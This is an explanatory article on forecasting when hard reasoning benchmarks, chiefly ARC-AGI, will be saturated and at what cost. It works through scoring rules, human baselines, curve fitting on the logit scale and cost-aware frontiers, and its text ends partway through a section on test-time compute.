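# Forecasting when a hard reasoning benchmark will be saturated, and at what cost

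## What it means to saturate a reasoning benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare systems. The frontier score is the best score any system has reached by a given date. It rises as developers release better systems, until it nears the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score achievable in practice. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling, so it can no longer distinguish between them.

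Companies consider benchmark scores when deciding whether to release a model, and governments consider them when writing policy. A saturated benchmark, which no longer distinguishes between models, is of little use to either. A harder replacement takes time and money to build, so people try to predict when saturation will happen. Forecasters may fit a curve to past scores and extend it, survey experts, or use prediction market odds. Others object that a date means little without a budget, since a puzzle can be solvable for a thousand dollars well before it is solvable for a few cents. Some researchers also doubt that past scores are much help in predicting performance on tasks designed to be new to the system.

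To predict when a benchmark will be saturated, a forecaster first has to choose what score counts as saturation. Much of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of three reasoning benchmarks for which the ARC Prize Foundation publishes both scores and costs. An obvious candidate for ARC-AGI is 85%, the grand prize threshold in the 2024 and 2025 competitions, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest benchmark.

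### The puzzles and the games

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI tasks in 2019 to test whether a system can learn a new rule from a handful of examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task usually shows about three pairs of grids, each pair made up of an input and its output. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to construct the matching output.

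An easy puzzle of this kind might show green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. In the outputs, yellow fills every closed outline, and the broken ones are unchanged. The solver has to work out this unstated rule, and the next task uses a different one. ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, keeps the grids but requires longer chains of reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that humans take an average of about 30 seconds to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

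ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover even the goal.

One of the public games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, tackled it with coding tools. Astra wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added rules for combat, then modelled the patrols. A human player has to work out roughly the same things by trial and error over the game's nine levels.

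### Hidden tasks, leaderboards and budgets

ARC Prize publishes some of its tasks and withholds the rest, because a developer could otherwise train a model on the answers. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games (with 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026)), 55 semi-private games and 55 private ones. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private games through the companies' own servers, which carries a small risk of leakage. It reserves the private games for its prize competition. The public games are easier, and the foundation does not count scores on them as official results. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves.

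The official leaderboard scores commercial models on the semi-private set and plots each score against the cost of the run. The separate prize competition, held on the data-science site Kaggle, uses the private set, and winners must publish their code to collect the money. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the limits for ARC-AGI-3 entries as no internet connection, one graphics processor and nine hours. For an earlier contest, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page lists a budget of \$50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. There is also a community leaderboard with self-reported scores, which the foundation does not normally verify. One benchmark can therefore have two or three frontier scores on the same day, so forecasters have to specify which one they are predicting.

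Cost per task is the money spent running a system divided by the number of tasks it attempted. Much of that money pays for test-time compute, the computation a system performs while answering rather than during training. The amount of compute varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Chollet and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while the Deep Think version used 138,000.

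A harness is the software around a model during a test. It determines what the model remembers from one move to the next, which tools it has and how its instructions are worded. The harness can affect the score as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off.

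### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 a score is simply the share of tasks solved. ARC-AGI-3 also measures how economically the system plays, and for this reason The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warns against comparing its scores with those on the older benchmarks. For every level that a system completes, the rule is:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

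Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't count, however long or expensive it is. The human figure comes from people playing the game for the first time. ARC Prize takes the upper median of the action counts among those who finished the level, which is the third-lowest count whether four or five people finished.

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions. A system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%. The foundation itself uses the 100-action example, but it could hardly arise on the official leaderboard as the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes it. To save money, the foundation stops a run at five times the human count, so the system would be cut off after 50 actions and get nothing for the level. The paper calls the loss negligible, which is reasonable because a level finished at exactly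 the limit would have earned only 4%.

The scoring rule has changed once since launch, when the baseline was the second-best human and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the switch to the median human and the 1.15 cap to April 14, 2026, and lists no later scoring changes. The maximum level score is still unclear, because the paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of 1.32, while the paper's text and the scoring page both give 1.15 as the maximum. The difference would only affect a system that comfortably beats people on some levels and lags behind them on others.

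A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In tu93, which has nine levels, the weights add up to 45, so the first level counts for about 2% of the game score and the last for 20%. A game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A system that completed the first eight levels of tu93 perfectly but not the ninth would score 80%. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all game scores.

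An 85% threshold is much stricter on ARC-AGI-3 than on its predecessors. A system that won every game but used 10% more actions than the baseline on each level would score only 83%.

### What people score

ARC Prize says that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this means that at least two members of the public beat each game, out of panels of around ten. Individual players won far less often. The foundation's table for the public games shows 10 wins in 10 plays on the easiest, 9 in 13 on tu93, and 2 in 14 on bp35. Across all the games in the table, players won 145 of 342 plays, or 42%.

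OpenAI estimates from the same gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% under the official rule. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a low human baseline, but the foundation's own win counts also suggest a low average. The human figures for the earlier benchmarks measure different things. Two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept only tasks that at least two testers had solved, which again ensures that people can solve each task but gives little information about the average score.

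Models can therefore reach the human average and the 85% threshold on quite different dates. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* declared the human baseline beaten, citing a score of 52.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, about 32 points below the threshold.

When Astra came out, ARC Prize scored it on ARC-AGI-3 at 62.7% with a minimal harness that is the same for every company's models, and at 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Whether Astra reached the 85% threshold therefore depends on which harness the forecaster had in mind. Both scores are above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. That estimate is for the public games, while Astra played the semi-private ones, but those are harder for people too, so the human average on them is probably even lower.

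### When scores stop separating models

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but far from that ceiling, the paper calls it stagnation. Passing 85% or beating the average person is not saturation in this strict sense, because two models can both do so and still differ by a measurable margin.

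One saturation index is based on the gap in score between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard. Dividing the gap by its standard error, which measures how much it could vary by chance depending on which tasks are in the test, gives a ratio R, and the index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. On this scale, 0.7 and above counts as high saturation and 0.9 and above as very high.

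The standard error depends on the number of tasks. The paper makes the debatable choice of replacing this number with its square root, so that huge test sets do not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 120-task benchmark and the fifth-best scores 85%. With the square root, the benchmark counts as if it had 11 tasks, and the index is 0.88, which is high. With all 120 tasks, the index is 0.25, which is low. By the usual 95% test, the five-point gap is within the noise either way. In the paper's check of how much this choice matters, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category.

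The index also has no term for closeness to the ceiling and treats the best score so far as the ceiling. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the four models on the official leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. A rough calculation from those scores gives an index of about 0.98, even though the models had stagnated at the bottom of the scale. The paper warns that the index can run high in such cases, so forecasters also need to look at how high the scores are.

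Despite those reservations, the study is the broadest survey of the question. It covers 60 text benchmarks, of which 29 show high or very high saturation (14 very high). That share rises with age, from 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years to 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend in the index is not statistically significant. Using the full number of tasks can only lower the index, so "nearly half" is best read as a high estimate.

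Several features that designers rely on made no visible difference to saturation. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were also newer, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for age. Hiding the test data did not seem to help either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

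Benchmarks with larger test sets or expert-written tasks did tend to be less saturated. The effect of size comes partly from how the index is calculated, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had resisted saturation despite long exposure, but The Decoder, writing when ARC-AGI-3 came out, described both of its predecessors as effectively saturated. Both descriptions can be true if the best model has passed the threshold while the fifth-best trails well behind, because the benchmark has then been beaten but can still rank models.

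A benchmark's tasks may still help measure models' ability after the scores have converged. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this using the transcripts that models produce while solving problems. The researchers used only questions that the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly, and only correct answers to them, so the scores carried no information. A language model then compared transcripts in pairs, and the researchers used its judgments to predict how newer models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. However, the method failed on the first reasoning models of early 2025, underestimating their ability.

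### Faulty tasks and the ceiling

A benchmark's ceiling is often below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 6 of 120 tasks, a system that solves every task scores 95%, and the frontier score will level off there however good systems become. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, though these include leaked test data and ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers.

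SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software and checks each repair with automatic tests, is a clear example of a false plateau. OpenAI examined the tasks that models kept failing and reported that many had tests that reject working solutions. It also concluded that scores increasingly reflected how much of the underlying code a model had seen in training. Someone who looked only at the flattening scores could have concluded that models had reached the limit of their ability. Errors in a benchmark can also inflate scores, since a model that has memorised a faulty answer key can score higher than one that answers every question correctly.

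A scoring rule can lower the highest achievable score even when the tasks have no errors. In the launch version of ARC-AGI-3, at least one level required an early blind guess, and players who guessed wrong could no longer finish in the minimum number of actions. ARC Prize found that a single unlucky choice could dominate a player's score when it was measured against the second-best human. Strong play elsewhere could not make up for it because no level could score above 100% at the time. These problems led to the April 2026 scoring change.

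A threshold above a benchmark's ceiling cannot be reached by honest means. The risk of setting one is small on ARC-AGI, where an 85% threshold is safely below the ceiling on all three versions. The two ARC-AGI-1 testers between them solved every private task, and at least two people solved each task in ARC-AGI-2. Astra's score of 99.9% shows that few if any games in the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3 are unwinnable.

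## The case for extrapolating past scores

The simplest way to predict when scores will reach a chosen threshold is to fit a curve to the frontier scores so far and find where it crosses that threshold. People who favour this method argue that AI progress has been regular enough, on enough benchmarks, for a fitted curve to be a better guide than intuition. Using the best score across the whole industry smooths out much of the variation caused by individual companies' setbacks and by new techniques that are hard to foresee.

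There is decent evidence for the regularity. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest. Across eight benchmarks, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive and averaged 0.82. On a core set of five benchmarks, a single number per model accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that two such overall measures of ability rose almost in a straight line with release date, with an R² of at least 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit).

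Krakauer points out that some of the correlation arises because later models are better at everything. This shared trend is a problem for someone studying the nature of intelligence, but it is useful to a forecaster. The claim about intuition has less support, because Pimpale and colleagues test their curves against later scores and one another, not against human forecasters.

### Fitting a line on the logit scale

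A benchmark score can't rise in a straight line for ever, because it has to stop at 100%. Scores usually climb slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. To straighten out this S-shape, forecasters convert each score to a logit:

logit(s) = ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

Here s is the score as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and 85% has a logit of 1.73. Moving up by one unit multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 2.7, which takes a system from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. If the odds grow by the same factor every month, the logits lie on a straight line:

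logit(s) = a + b × t

The forecaster picks the values of a and b that bring the line closest to the frontier scores, where t is the release date. The line reaches a threshold T at

date = (logit(T) − a) ÷ b

Pimpale and colleagues call this a one-step method because it predicts the score directly from the date. They fit the curve only to frontier models, those that no earlier model had outscored. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, GPT-5 would not count because xAI's slightly older Grok 4 had scored about 16%. GPT-5 scored 9.9%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*.

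A forecaster can also replace the date with the logarithm of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model). Unlike the date, compute is a cause of progress. However, companies no longer disclose it for most frontier models, and a forecast based on compute still requires forecasting how fast compute will grow.

### Dating 85% on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a good benchmark for trying the one-step method because the best commercial score rose from almost nothing to 85% in a year. In April 2025, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored no more than 3%. On October 9, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 18.3%. If we take the o3 score as 3.0%, the logits are −3.48 and −1.50, a gain of 1.98 in 170 days. Reaching 85% requires a further gain of 3.23. At the same rate, that would take 277 days, so the forecast date is July 13, 2026.

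On December 11, 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2%, a logit of 0.17. A line through the October and December scores rises 1.66 in 63 days, more than twice as steep as the earlier line. At that rate, the remaining 1.57 would take 59 days, which gives February 8, 2026. A forecaster who always used the two latest scores would have moved the predicted date five months earlier after one new result.

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on February 12, 2026, four days after the date from the steeper line but just short of the 85% threshold. GPT-5.5 was the first model to reach a verified 85%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) dates its release to April 23. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports that it scored 85.0% at about a seventh of Deep Think's cost per task. Relative to April 23, the October forecast was 81 days too late and the December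 forecast 74 days too early.

The last 0.4 points took 70 days, when either fitted line implied one to three. A fitted line rises every day, but the top score rises only when somebody releases a better system, so a forecast from the line can easily be off by the time between two releases.

Fitting one line to all three scores by least squares works much better here, predicting April 17, 2026, six days before GPT-5.5. This is a good reason to use every frontier score and not just the last two, but the six-day miss is mostly luck. With three points there is very little to check the fit against, and the line is well off in December, when it gives 46.5% instead of 54.2%.

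These dates also depend on leaving out systems that outsiders built on top of commercial models. Jeremy Berman, an independent researcher, had a program in which Grok 4 wrote candidate rules in plain English and tested them on the example grids. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, by Berman, reports that it scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The result was public by September 17, 2025, when Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) discussed it alongside another custom program that scored 26.0%. A line from o3's score to Berman's reaches 85% on about February 13, 2026, five months earlier than the line through GPT-5 Pro.

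Custom systems may also have passed 85% before GPT-5.5 did. IntuitionLabs lists scores of 95.1% and 97.9% for two of them, alongside commercial models from early 2026. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether such systems count and who has to verify the score.

### Forecasting ability first, then the score

A new benchmark has only a few frontier scores, so one result can move the forecast saturation date a lot. Two-step methods address this by also using data from other benchmarks. The forecaster first estimates each model's latent capability, a single number based on its results across many tests, and fits a straight line to the frontier of that number over time. The forecaster then fits an S-curve to convert latent capability into a score on the new benchmark. This second fit can also include weaker models, on the assumption that the relationship between capability and score is the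 same for them.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods. Each used either release date or training compute to predict the benchmark score, directly or through one of two measures of latent capability. One measure, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other is a chess-style Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

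The backtest used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, split by release date into four groups. Each method predicted the second group's scores after being fitted to the first, the third's after being fitted to the first two, and the fourth's after being fitted to the first three. The figures below are root-mean-square errors for frontier models, in percentage points. This measure gives extra weight to large misses.

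| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method forecast from release date through PC-1, and its error was about a third smaller than when forecasting directly from the date. The intermediate step doesn't always help, since going from compute through Elo was the worst method. The backtest is weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead, because it had few frontier models to test on and some of the test periods lasted only two months.

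An error of 8 points can cause a fairly large error in the date. On the three-score line for ARC-AGI-2, the frontier takes about three months to go from 77% to 93%, the scores 8 points below and above the 85% threshold.

Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts in early 2025, basing them on Elo ratings instead of PC-1 because almost every public frontier model has one. They forecast that the best systems would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, by January 2026. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported 80.0% for that model, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives 76.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The forecast was 7 points above GPT-5.2's score, which is a respectable result for a forecast made most of a year ahead. The error was also smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest.

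It is more surprising that the forecast was too high. They had warned that it might be too low, because their method ignored the growth of test-time compute. One possible explanation is that their curve assumed a maximum score of 100%, although the benchmark's faulty tests made the real maximum lower.

The same method also forecasts dates, but the intervals are wide. The central forecast for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, it was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. All the intervals extended further after the central date than before it.

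### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, take the idea of latent capability further by putting models and benchmarks on the same scale. Their equation for the score of a model m on a benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the function σ converts logits back into scores. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The slope α_b depends on how similar the tasks are in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

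The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks from 179 models, each with results on at least four of the benchmarks. Because many pairs of benchmarks share some models, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI, the research organisation where three of the five researchers work, uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates continuously and reports on a different numerical scale.

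The fit uses no dates, yet frontier capability rose roughly in a straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). By the equation, the logit of the frontier score on any benchmark should therefore rise by 0.55 × α_b a year. This gives the same kind of line as the one-step method, but estimates the rate of progress from dozens of benchmarks instead of one.

Suppose a new benchmark has a difficulty of 3.0 and a slope of 4. GPT-5 would score about 20% on it. A score of 85% requires a capability of 3.0 + 1.73 ÷ 4, or 3.43. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, models would reach that level about 17 months after GPT-5. Uncertainty in the growth rate widens this to between 14 and 21 months, assuming the difficulty and slope are known.

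Ho and colleagues tested the method as a forecast by hiding all data from after the start of September 2024 and extending the earlier trend. The extended trend slightly underestimated the next year of progress. They chose that cut-off because it fell just before the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cut-off was of this type, so this was about the hardest cut-off they could have chosen. A small miss on such a hard test is encouraging, although they were predicting overall capability, not the date at which a particular benchmark would saturate.

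A small error in estimating a model's capability can cause a large error in its predicted score. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other in capability. On the imaginary benchmark above, if the forecast is 85% and the capability estimate is off by up to 0.2 units, the true score could be anywhere from 72% to 93%.

The trend may not have been a single straight line either. When the researchers allowed for one change of pace, the best fit had growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. At the faster rate, the 17 months in the example become 14. This acceleration is uncertain, because the same procedure also found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

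Ho and colleagues acknowledge that using a single number has weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, so models specialise to some extent. This specialisation may be increasing. In Krakauer's data on four benchmarks, the share of variation that one number explains fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those from after September 2024, though the later group contains only four models.

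The fit also tends to overestimate a new benchmark's difficulty when almost every model so far has scored near zero, so the forecast date will probably be too late. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may be more useful when it depends on skills that the general scale does not measure.

ARC-AGI-2 looks like one of those cases. If capability rises steadily, the logit of the frontier score should too. On ARC-AGI-2, it rose by 4.3 units a year between April and October 2025 and by 9.6 units a year between October and December. General ability could have improved faster that autumn, but models could also have improved at grid puzzles in particular, which a forecast from the general trend would have missed.

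### The choice of curve and ceiling

All these methods assume a logistic curve, whose approach to the ceiling mirrors its climb from the floor. The Gompertz curve, a common alternative, is also S-shaped, but it rises fastest at about 37% of the ceiling instead of 50% and then takes longer to level off. For a ceiling of 100%, its equivalent of the logit is −ln(−ln(s)).

Krakauer fitted logistic, Gompertz and straight-line models to the frontier scores on five benchmarks and compared them using the AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better. The logistic curve had the lowest AIC on two benchmarks, the straight line on two and the Gompertz curve on one, but several of the differences were extremely small. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the logistic curve had an AIC of 16.7 and the Gompertz curve 16.8, so the data give no real reason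 to prefer either.

However, the choice of curve can change the forecast date a lot. The logistic curve through the April and October 2025 scores on ARC-AGI-2 reached 85% on July 13, 2026. A Gompertz curve through the same two points reaches it on April 12, 2027, nine months later and almost a year after GPT-5.5 actually did. With the October and December scores, the two forecasts are only about three weeks apart. Curves that fit past data equally well can give very different dates when the latest score is far below the threshold, which is when people most want a forecast.

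The forecaster also has to choose a ceiling. If the highest achievable score is L instead of 100%, the logit becomes ln(s ÷ (L − s)). This usually makes little difference for an 85% threshold. In an extrapolation from the April and October scores on ARC-AGI-2, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 96% delays the forecast date by about three weeks. For a 95% threshold, which is much closer to the ceiling, the delay is more than four months.

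Estimating the ceiling, L, from the data can give badly wrong values. Krakauer's fit put the ceiling of GPQA Diamond at 92%, which would mean that no system could ever reach 95%. But GPT-5.2 had already scored 92.4% in December 2025, and OpenAI reported 96% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The same method gave an impossible ceiling of 104% for HumanEval, a programming test.

The curve had four adjustable parameters and only eight frontier scores on GPQA Diamond to fit. With so little data, a pause between major advances looks the same as the approach to a ceiling. Krakauer was describing growth up to that point, and the curve does that well enough, but describing past scores closely is much easier than predicting the next ones.

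Checking the answer key is a more reliable way to find the ceiling. If that isn't possible, a forecaster can check whether strong models from different companies stop at the same score. On ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries at exactly 98.5% between June and November 2026, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and none higher. That looks much more like a real ceiling, perhaps because a few tasks have wrong or ambiguous answers. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't show the same pattern yet. Its top score rose from 95.0% in September to 95.8% in November, so its ceiling is at least 95.8%.

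### What has to stay the same

A forecaster can extrapolate past scores without knowing why they are rising, as long as the mix of causes stays reasonably stable or a slowdown in one cause coincides with a speed-up in another. Two of these causes are more training compute and better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, though their figures for different model families range from no improvement to fiftyfold. They note that growth in compute could slow, and that AI systems could speed up progress by helping with research.

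Companies can also improve at a particular benchmark. ARC Prize (2025) reviewed that year's results and suspected that models were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, meaning that they had been trained on so many similar puzzles that their scores overstated their general ability. For example, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the standard ARC colour names for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it helped. The reason scores rise may not matter for a forecast of the ARC-AGI-2 score. But a company can only gain so much from practising one type of puzzle, so a burst of this kind of progress may not last or carry over to the next benchmark.

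Extrapolation also requires scores well above zero. A score of zero has no logit, and just above zero a single task can change the forecast. The Decoder gives o3's ARC-AGI-2 score as 2.9% at its medium reasoning setting and 1.9% at its low one. Starting the April–October line at 2.9% instead of 3.0% moves the forecast date for reaching 85% from July 13 to July 9, 2026. Starting it at 1.9% moves the date to May 21. On a set of 120 tasks, one percentage point is about one task, so roughly one extra failure in April makes the forecast more than seven weeks earlier. A lower starting score gives an earlier date because it makes the line steeper.

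Finally, the scores have to come from tests run in comparable ways. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple harness, while the best public harness known to use the same model got 62.2%. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize verified that software from Poetiq, an AI company, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. A plot that mixes scores from different harnesses can show rapid progress when the underlying model hasn't changed.

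A series of past scores can show a decline. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark of the same name, a preview of o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024 with an enormous amount of test-time compute. The version OpenAI released publicly in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. A frontier that includes the preview starts 35 points higher and four months earlier than one that includes only public models.

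Pimpale and colleagues dealt with the problem by making two forecasts. One used the best published results from any harness to estimate the true frontier, though those results weren't strictly comparable. The other used a single simple harness for every model, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. The forecast date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026 using the best published results and January 2028 using the simple harness.

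## The case for forecasting a date at a stated cost

Only one of Pimpale and colleagues' two forecasts included a limit on what each run could use, but there are two reasons to state a budget every time. If a benchmark is meant to measure intelligence, a very expensive success may be weak evidence of it. Most people who use a forecast for planning also need to know when they will be able to afford a system.

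### Efficiency as a definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019) introduced the first ARC-AGI tasks in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The paper distinguished skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which it defined as how efficiently the system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

If a person plays chess well, we can assume they are intelligent, because they must have learned it using abilities that would help them with many other things. We can't assume the same of a chess program, because its skill may come from its programmers' knowledge or from more practice than any person could manage. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, a developer can give a program almost any level of skill. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task itself is to learn new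 skills across a broad range.

This warning was about knowledge and training data, not computing. The 2019 paper discusses efficiency in computation, time and energy separately from its main definition. ARC Prize has since given running costs a much larger role. It plots scores against costs on its leaderboard because it describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

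With enough computing power, a system can replace insight with search. Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning, so a program can generate thousands of candidate rules and keep any that reproduce the example grids. Its score then depends partly on how many candidates its developer can pay for. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the ARC-AGI benchmarks, lists vulnerability to this kind of search among the weaknesses that led to ARC-AGI-2. A cap on cost per task limits the search, which makes it harder to reach a high score by spending more.

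A cap in dollars is only a rough test of efficiency. If the price of computing halves, a system looks twice as efficient without having changed. A cap on running costs also ignores spending on training, which was the subject of Chollet's original warning. The winners of the 2025 ARC Prize competition had to work within Kaggle's tight computing limits, yet according to Vahdati and colleagues, they needed hundreds of thousands of artificial training examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

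*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, raises a different problem. A definition tied this closely to one kind of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that kind of puzzle, and a cost limit would not fix that. The definition gives some support for reporting costs, but the practical case for a budget is stronger.

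### The best score as a surface

A forecaster can consider the best score at each of a range of budgets, rather than one frontier score for each date. Suppose S(c, t) is the best score that any system has reached by date t at a cost of c or less per task. Plotted against date and cost, S is a surface whose height is the score. The height can't fall as time passes or as the budget grows, because a result that counts at one date and budget also counts at any later date or larger budget.

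Holding the date fixed gives a curve of score against cost, called the Pareto frontier, made up of the systems that no other system beats on both. Holding the budget fixed gives a history of the best affordable score. Holding the score fixed gives a contour line, which shows the lowest cost of reaching that score at each date. The date at a given budget is when the contour for the threshold score drops to that budget.

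Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, fit a simple version of this surface, a tilted plane on the logit scale:

logit(s) = a + b × t + k × ln(c)

Here b is the yearly improvement at a fixed cost, and k is the gain from extra spending. The researchers compared b with the slope they got when they left cost out. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, progress at a fixed cost was about half as fast as the overall trend. Cost made much less difference on SWE-bench Verified and on AIME, a set of competition mathematics questions. This may be because reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) improved models on those tasks without directly making them more expensive to run.

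On this plane, the cost of a fixed score falls by a factor g = e^(b/k) each year. If spending at the frontier rises by a factor h each year, the share of headline progress that comes from spending is

ln(h) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(h))

The same study found that each year the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10, while the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. Combining the extremes of those ranges gives a share between about a third and two-thirds, consistent with the half on GPQA Diamond.

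Anyone who extrapolates frontier scores is also extrapolating spending, usually without mentioning it. If spending grew fivefold a year from \$10 a task, it would reach \$1,250 after three years. Developers will eventually stop raising spending that quickly, and the trend in scores should then slow even if the technology keeps improving at the same pace.

How much a budget slows progress depends on how tight it is. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked at the longest tasks, in human working time, that models have a better than even chance of completing for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. It concluded that progress was just as fast with caps from 1/4 down to 1/32 of the human cost. In its data, the longer tasks on which models succeeded weren't especially expensive. A cap can't slow progress much if most successful runs already cost less than it allows,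 so this result is compatible with the slowdown on GPQA Diamond.

### Why extra spending helps less and less

A model can use test-time compute to reason for longer, check its work, or make several attempts and choose between them. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt and can recognise a correct answer. Its chance of success rises to 59% with four attempts and 97% with 16. The first three extra attempts add 39 percentage points, and the next 12 add 38.

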